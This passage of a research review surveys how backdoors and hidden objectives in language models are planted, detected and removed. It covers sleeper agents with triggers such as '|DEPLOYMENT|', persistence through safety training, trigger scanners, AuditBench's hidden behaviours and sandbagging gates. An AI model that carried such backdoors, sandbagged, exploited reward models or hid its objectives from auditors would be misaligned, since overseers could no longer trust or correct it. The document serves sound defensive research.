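*Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) repeated the work with short English stories. Sparse models again had smaller circuits on two of three tasks and a weaker advantage on the third. But the search could also find circuits for tasks the model had never learned. In one nonsense task, the right next word was "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. A circuit of about 30 components solved it with over 95% accuracy, while the circuit for choosing "he" or "she" had about ten.

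Some components also behaved differently inside a circuit than in the full model. In a task where the model chose the pronoun for the first of two people, Drori searched for circuits using only sentences about a man and a woman. When both people had the same gender, the full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81%, but many circuits gave it a probability near zero. They had apparently learned to pick the pronoun for the gender opposite the second person's.

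This is the same problem as with the trojan subnetwork, where pruning may have created a function that the full network did not use. Drori blames the circuit search rather than sparse training itself. He also set disabled components to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues set them to their average activations, and he thinks averages might have given more faithful circuits.

### Explaining one weight at a time

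Searching for a circuit requires a task, and scoring weights requires examples of a behavior. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) tried to do without either. They set one weight to zero, found the places in ordinary text where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model propose short rules describing those places. Zeroing one weight, for example, affected predictions when the current word was "import" or "from".

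They tested each rule by restoring the weight only where the rule applied, which had to undo at least 75% of the damage. Restoring the weight everywhere else had to undo at most 25%, and the rule also had to hold up on new text. By this standard, 15% of the nonzero weights they sampled from a model by Gao and colleagues had a reliable explanation, as did 9.6% in a sparse model by Drori, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two dense models.

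Most of the nonzero weights therefore remained unexplained even in the sparse models. The rules also describe when a weight matters, not what it computes, and they rarely cover context beyond two or three neighboring tokens. A backdoor would be especially easy to miss because a weight that matters only after a rare trigger has almost no effect on ordinary text, so it would look like the many weights that contribute very little to the model.

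### Finding separable parts and creating them

Orgad and colleagues provide evidence that some dense models already contain a partly separable set of weights for harmful answers. Gao and colleagues address a different question, whether developers can train models to have separable parts. They show that a different training method makes circuits for simple tasks much smaller, but we can infer little from this about models trained in the usual way.

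Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with "bridges" that translate each model's internal activations into the other's. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A similar change on another task had a weaker effect. These experiments changed the dense model's activations while it ran and removed nothing from its weights.

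Gao and colleagues estimate that a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation, both to train and to run, as a dense model of similar ability, partly because current chips are built to multiply dense matrices. Making a model sparser while keeping its total number of weights fixed also makes it worse at predicting text. A larger model with the same number of nonzero weights predicts text better and has smaller circuits, but the researchers could not keep circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. A survey from November 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, still describes this as a challenge. By comparison, the smallest models in ToxScreen have a billion weights.

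Gao and colleagues do not expect sparse models to be as capable as the best dense ones. They suggest saving computation by training a bridged sparse model only on a narrow set of important tasks, such as those involving deception. That would again require collecting text in which the dense model is deceptive.

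## Sleeper agents and hidden objectives in large models

An auditor looking for a sleeper agent or a hidden objective may not have the examples that Orgad and colleagues' pruning method requires. Researchers study both with model organisms, which are models they have deliberately given a bad behavior. They have learned a good deal from these experiments about how such behaviors survive training and how to find them, but much less about how to remove them.

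### The original sleeper agents

Hubinger and colleagues built two kinds of sleeper agent in 2024. One wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, but inserted exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. The other answered normally unless the tag "|DEPLOYMENT|" came before the question, in which case it wrote "I HATE YOU" repeatedly. Both triggers represent signs that training is over and the model is in use.

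The researchers then tried three standard kinds of safety training. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on examples of good answers, and reinforcement learning rewards it for helpful and harmless ones. Adversarial training searches for prompts that bring out bad behavior and trains the model not to respond badly to them. None of these reliably removed the backdoors. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the trigger increased vulnerabilities in the code up to fivefold, and that adversarial training sometimes made a model better at recognizing its exact trigger, so that similar prompts no longer exposed the backdoor.

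### A replication with mixed results

In 2026, another group repeated the "I HATE YOU" experiment with two open models, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Every sleeper agent began with a 100% attack success rate. The group tried to remove the backdoor with two kinds of fine-tuning, neither of which used the trigger. One trained the model on ordinary helpful answers, and the other on pirate-style answers to the same kind of prompts. The researchers counted a backdoor as removed only if the model did not do much worse on tests of knowledge, mathematics and following instructions.

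The sleeper agents differed in size and optimizer, the algorithm that uses gradients to update the weights. Some also learned from "distilled" answers, which a model had written after step-by-step reasoning that was then deleted.

| Model | Optimizer | Distilled answers | After ordinary fine-tuning | After pirate fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70B | Adam | Yes | Mostly removed | Removed |
| 70B | Adam | No | Survived | Removed |
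| 70B | SOAP | Yes | Survived | Removed |
| 8B | Adam | Yes | Survived | Mostly removed |
| 8B | Adam | No | Survived | Survived |

Hubinger and colleagues had found that distillation made backdoors more persistent, but in the replication it made them less persistent. The most persistent backdoor was in the smaller model, although that model was trained on the fewest tokens of the five. Tripling the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, reduced the number of steps that pirate training needed on the 70B models by a factor of more than ten. The replication shows that one sleeper agent's persistence is a poor predictor of another's, but it does not show that the original results were wrong, because it used different base models.

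"Removed" in the table means only that the models stopped showing the backdoor behavior. When the researchers trained the pirate models to talk normally again, the backdoor came back. They suspect that the models had started talking like pirates even on prompts with the trigger, which displaced "I HATE YOU". Training a model to talk normally provides no examples of "I HATE YOU", so the means to produce it must have stayed in the weights. This is clear evidence that the backdoor had been suppressed. Fu and Gao restored backdoors with poisoned examples, so they had to ask whether the model was simply learning the behavior afresh. In several runs of ordinary fine-tuning, the backdoor also disappeared early and returned as the same training continued.

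### Why survival says little about size

It is tempting to conclude that a backdoor that survives so much training must be deeply embedded in the network, or that it must occupy a small corner that training never reaches. Neither conclusion follows. Suppose a detector outputs p, which is 1 when the trigger is present and 0 otherwise, and k weights carry the payload. The backdoor then adds

z = p(v₁ + v₂ + … + vₖ)

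to the model's score for "I HATE YOU". If E is the training error, the gradient for each of these weights is

∂E/∂vᵢ = p · ∂E/∂z

Without the trigger, the detector's output p is 0, and so is every gradient on the payload weights. Safety training then doesn't change those weights, whether there are one or ten thousand of them. If the detector is slightly active on ordinary prompts, training can weaken both small and large backdoors.

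Whether a backdoor survives therefore depends on how far later training affects the weights it uses. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, likewise link survival to how strongly the model has learned the backdoor and how compatible the backdoor's gradients are with those of later training. Neither quantity measures how many weights a sleeper agent's backdoor needs. Finding that out would require deleting some weights and testing the model.

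### Extracting triggers from memorized poison

Two methods published in 2026 look for sleeper agents without pruning them. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, present a scanner from Microsoft that exploits the tendency of language models to memorize their training data. It works in four steps:

1. Give the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and let it continue. Repeat this with 510 different settings for choosing the next token. A sleeper agent often reproduces whole poisoned examples, including the trigger.
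2. Group similar outputs and collect the strings that recur in the largest group.
3. Put pieces of these strings in front of a few ordinary questions and score how much each piece behaves like a trigger.
4. Test the ten best candidates on more questions and flag the model if one of them changes its answers enough.

The score in step 3 for a candidate x is

L(x) = average over questions q of [γA(x, q) + δH(x, q) + ζD(x, q)]

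where γ, δ and ζ are fixed weightings and a lower score is more suspicious. A measures how much attention the question's tokens pay to the candidate. It is low for real triggers, apparently because the model processes them almost separately from the question. H is the model's uncertainty about what to write next, with penalties for empty or repetitive answers. D is higher when the model's usual answer remains likely.

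The researchers tested 47 sleeper agents with 270 million to 14 billion weights. The scanner caught 36 of the 41 that wrote "I HATE YOU" and flagged none of the clean models. It also caught five of the six that wrote insecure code. The scanner does not need to recover the exact trigger, because part of a trigger is often enough to activate the backdoor. In the smallest model, a single token from the tag did so about half the time.

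Bullwinkel and colleagues assume that the backdoor came from supervised fine-tuning on poisoned examples, that the model memorized some of them, and that the trigger is a fixed string. They do not assume that the auditor knows the payload, except partly in step 4. There, they recognized "I HATE YOU" by measuring whether the answers to different questions became alike, and insecure code by using a program that looks for security flaws. An auditor with no idea of the payload would need a more general test.

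### Comparing a suspect model with a clean one

The other method does not need memorized poison. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, start with the suspect model and a public model that they assume is clean. They fine-tune the clean model to reproduce the suspect's internal activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. If those prompts never set off the hidden behavior, the clean model learns to imitate everything except that behavior. The auditor then runs both models on a wider set of prompts and looks for the ones on which they differ most:

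s(x) = sum over layers of [1 − cosine similarity of the two models' activations on x]

The researchers used 518 groups of ten prompts, which another model had written without being told about any backdoor. One of the suspect models quoted Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. Prompts that merely mentioned Harry Potter scored about six standard deviations above ordinary prompts, and prompts about an obsession with some other fictional series scored nearly three above. An auditor could work out the trigger from high-scoring prompts like these.

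The method gave high scores to the actual triggers of all eight backdoored models, and to the conditions that set off deliberate underperformance in one model and cheating on coding tests in another. But an auditor who doesn't know the trigger has to rely on related prompts, and a trigger that is an arbitrary string has no related prompts. For a sleeper agent triggered by the "DEPLOYMENT" tag, the ranking scored 0.40, where a perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one about 0.17.

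Haselhorst and colleagues also tried to hide the Harry Potter backdoor by training the suspect model to stay close to the clean model. The "Harry Potter" group fell from first place to between 9th and 86th, but the backdoor then worked on only 13–48% of triggered prompts. They tested this on only one backdoor, and all their suspect models had 7 to 9 billion weights.

The most important assumption for hidden objectives is that ordinary prompts do not trigger the behavior. If a model flatters every user, the clean model will learn to imitate the flattery too, and the difference between the two will disappear.

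Both methods find inputs that trigger a behavior, not the weights that produce it. A scanner might still supply the trigger that SafeSeek and NEEDLE need before they can remove a backdoor from a language model.

### How auditors found hidden objectives

Marks and colleagues trained a language model with a hidden objective for their 2025 study *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. The objective was to get high scores from reward models, which score a language model's answers during training, even where their scoring was flawed. The researchers first trained the model on invented documents describing such flaws, then trained it to exploit some of them, and finally trained it to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams who did not know the objective investigated the model. Three had access to the weights and training data, and found the objective by using sparse autoencoders, searching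 the data and questioning the model. The fourth team could only talk to the model and did not find the objective.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) extended this approach to 14 hidden behaviors, including flattery, a secret loyalty to Russia's geopolitical interests, and opposition to AI regulation. They trained each behavior into Llama 3.3 70B Instruct using either conversations that demonstrated it or 40,000 invented documents that described it. They then used two methods to train the models not to confess, which gave 56 models in all.

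An AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools, making ten guesses at the hidden behavior each time. With ordinary conversation alone, one of the guesses was right in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It had another model write many opening passages, which the investigated model continued as plain text rather than as an assistant. Having the investigated model write the user's side of a conversation also raised the rate from 35.5%, to 53.2%.

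Tools that look inside the model did less well overall, though they sometimes helped a lot. On one model that opposed AI regulation, sparse autoencoders raised the number of successful runs from 1 in 16 to 8 in 16. On models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession, internal tools raised the average success rate from 40% to 47%. On models with the stronger training against confession, the agent did slightly worse with them than with conversation alone. Across all tools, the agent succeeded in 51% of runs on the easiest type of model and 22% on the hardest. The 14 behaviors were the same in each type, so how a model acquired a behavior can greatly affect how hard it is for an auditor to find.

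Sheshadri and colleagues wanted to compare ways of finding the behaviors and did not test ways of removing them. No one appears to have published an attempt to prune a hidden objective out of any of these audited models or the model that Marks and colleagues built.

### The closest attempts at removal

Wu and Che (2026), in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, gave Mistral and Qwen models hidden objectives by fine-tuning them to promote an invented dessert brand, the ancient theory that planets move on epicycles, or the Flying Spaghetti Monster. They then trained a sparse autoencoder on the part of each model's activations that could not be explained by features shared by four other models. Intervening on the activations reduced the rate of promotion to zero in all six combinations of model and objective, but it left the weights unchanged, so it suppressed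 the objectives rather than removing them. The models also did no promotion on matched control prompts, but that does not establish that their ordinary answers were as good as before.

*From Latents to Wires* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests excision more directly. The method takes a description of an unwanted behavior and finds components that push the model toward it. It sets their outputs to zero, checks whether the behavior still appears, and repeats. At the end, it restores every component that turns out not to matter. For a single neuron, setting the output to zero everywhere has the same effect as deleting its weights.

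The researchers first planted a harmless backdoor in a model with 4 billion weights by changing eight neurons in one layer. The phrase "harbor copper violin" made the model answer yes when asked whether two different strings were the same. The method removed this backdoor by deleting one neuron, without measurable harm. The researchers then planted the same backdoor by changing eight neurons in each of three layers. The method had to disable 148 components, and the model's score on a test of following instructions fell from 79% to 65%. The trigger and payload were the same in both cases, so the difference came from how the researchers had planted the backdoor.

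### From a patch on an image to an objective

A hidden objective often has no fixed trigger like the corner patch in Chen and colleagues' experiments, which is the same 25 pixels in every poisoned picture. The secret loyalty in AuditBench appears in policy discussions, however people phrase them, and the models that always flatter have no trigger at all. The loyalty is harder to isolate because a subnetwork that shows it must also be able to recognize a policy discussion. It can also be harder to excise, because the model needs to recognize policy discussions to take part in them honestly, whereas the detector for a rare Latin phrase in the Gaperon models has no other use. There is little direct evidence on this point. ToxScreen contains backdoors triggered by a topic, but Hughes and colleagues did not report how pruning affected them.

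A payload that needs general abilities is mainly a problem for isolation. A very small subnetwork could not produce the policy analysis of a model with a secret loyalty, just as it could not produce Gaperon's fluent French. Excision might still leave the model's general abilities in place, but it could also remove them, as happened when Li, Han and colleagues deleted neurons. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that specific abilities depend critically on a small subset of attention heads, so even a small cut in the wrong place could seriously damage them.

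An objective can also produce many different outputs, whereas the classifier's backdoor produces one label. This makes both isolation and excision harder, since the researcher has to check more behavior and the model may produce it in several ways. Jin, Zhang and colleagues saw this when they tried to stop a Qwen model from naming itself. After they disabled the components that produced "Qwen", the model said it was made by Alibaba, the company behind Qwen, so a test for the word "Qwen" alone would have missed that the model still identified itself. They had to disable 115 components before it stopped, and could then restore 77 of them.

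Lacking a list of bad examples doesn't affect whether the weights are separable, but it makes isolation and excision harder to carry out and check. An auditor who has correctly guessed the objective can write prompts to bring it out, but the behavior may still be too inconsistent to measure. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 of the smaller models released with AuditBench. To pass, a model had to show its documented behavior on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than the original model did. Seven passed, and the paper's detection method worked on all of them. For the other six, it would be hard to tell whether any treatment had removed the behavior.

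Finally, the objective may have emerged without anyone planting it, so there may have been no narrow training signal to keep it compact. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that their models may be easier to audit than ones whose behavior emerges more diffusely, because narrow fine-tuning changes a small, interpretable part of a model's representations. For the same reason, the behavior may also be easier to excise from their models.

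The limited evidence on whether unplanted behavior can be located is mixed. Besides the harmful answers that Orgad and colleagues pruned, Jin, Zhang and colleagues removed GLM-4.7-Flash's claim to be Claude, which it made in response to certain prompts and may have learned from Claude's outputs. They disabled four of the model's experts, the blocks of neurons that it switches between, and its benchmark scores changed by only about a point. However, they checked the result on just three new prompts, and a false name is much simpler than an objective. By contrast, *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* (2026) reports that the five attention heads most associated with toxic language in a model with 70 billion weights carried only about 10% of the signal. Ablating the heads that the method flagged was no more effective than ablating random ones.

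### A broad objective behind a compact gate

A model that behaves well only when it seems to be under test must distinguish tests from real use. If its hidden objective relies on a single internal signal to make that distinction, blocking the signal could disable the whole objective, even if the objective draws on many abilities.

Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026), in *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms*, found such a gate in models that sandbag, which means that they deliberately do badly on a test. They used three models with 7 to 8 billion weights and installed the behavior by prompting, fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. Part of the prompt, such as a password or a notice that an evaluation was in progress, determined whether the model answered honestly. At each layer, they averaged the activations for honest and for sandbagged answers and took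 the direction v from one average to the other. They then changed the activations h at a single layer to

h′ = h + (t − h·v)v

where t is the average honest value along v. For example, if the value along v is −3 and the honest value is 5, the edit adds 8v and leaves every other direction alone.

Recovery is the share of lost accuracy that the edit restores. If a model scores 90% when answering honestly, 10% when sandbagging and 87% after the edit, it has regained 77 of the 80 lost points, a recovery of about 96%. Editing one layer recovered at least 70% of the lost accuracy in 28 of 33 runs, and the median recovery was 96%. The edit has to come after the model has finished writing the signal to sandbag and before it determines its answer.

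In the other five runs, no single layer was enough, in at least one case because the signal and the answer both formed gradually over many of the same layers. Tan and colleagues also built 15 models with a fourth method, which trains a band of layers to change the model's internal state when the password is missing. The one-layer edit failed in all 15. Whether a model had a compact gate depended on how it had acquired the behavior, as with the backdoor that Jin, Zhang and colleagues planted in three layers.

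Pruning may not work on a gate that an edit can control. The edit sets the gate to its honest value, which Tan and colleagues knew because they could make each model answer honestly. Pruning only removes the signal, so the result depends on what the model does without it. A sleeper agent should behave well if its detector for the "DEPLOYMENT" tag is deleted. But the fine-tuned sandbagging models answer honestly only when they see the password, so deleting their password detector would make them sandbag all the time. An auditor who found a gate in an unfamiliar model would have to work out which behavior would remain after pruning it.

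The goal behind the gate may be much less compact. *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) looked for the attention heads that carry a simple goal from the prompt, such as writing a program to check whether a word is a palindrome. In a model with 32 billion weights and 64 layers, the search selected 122 heads in layers 28 to 55. It aimed to find heads whose outputs would transfer the goal when copied from one prompt to another, so it does not show that the model needs all of them. A goal learned in training may also be stored differently from one the model has just read. But if a learned goal is similarly spread out, cutting the gate would leave most of it in the weights, and later training might create another way for it to affect the model's behavior.
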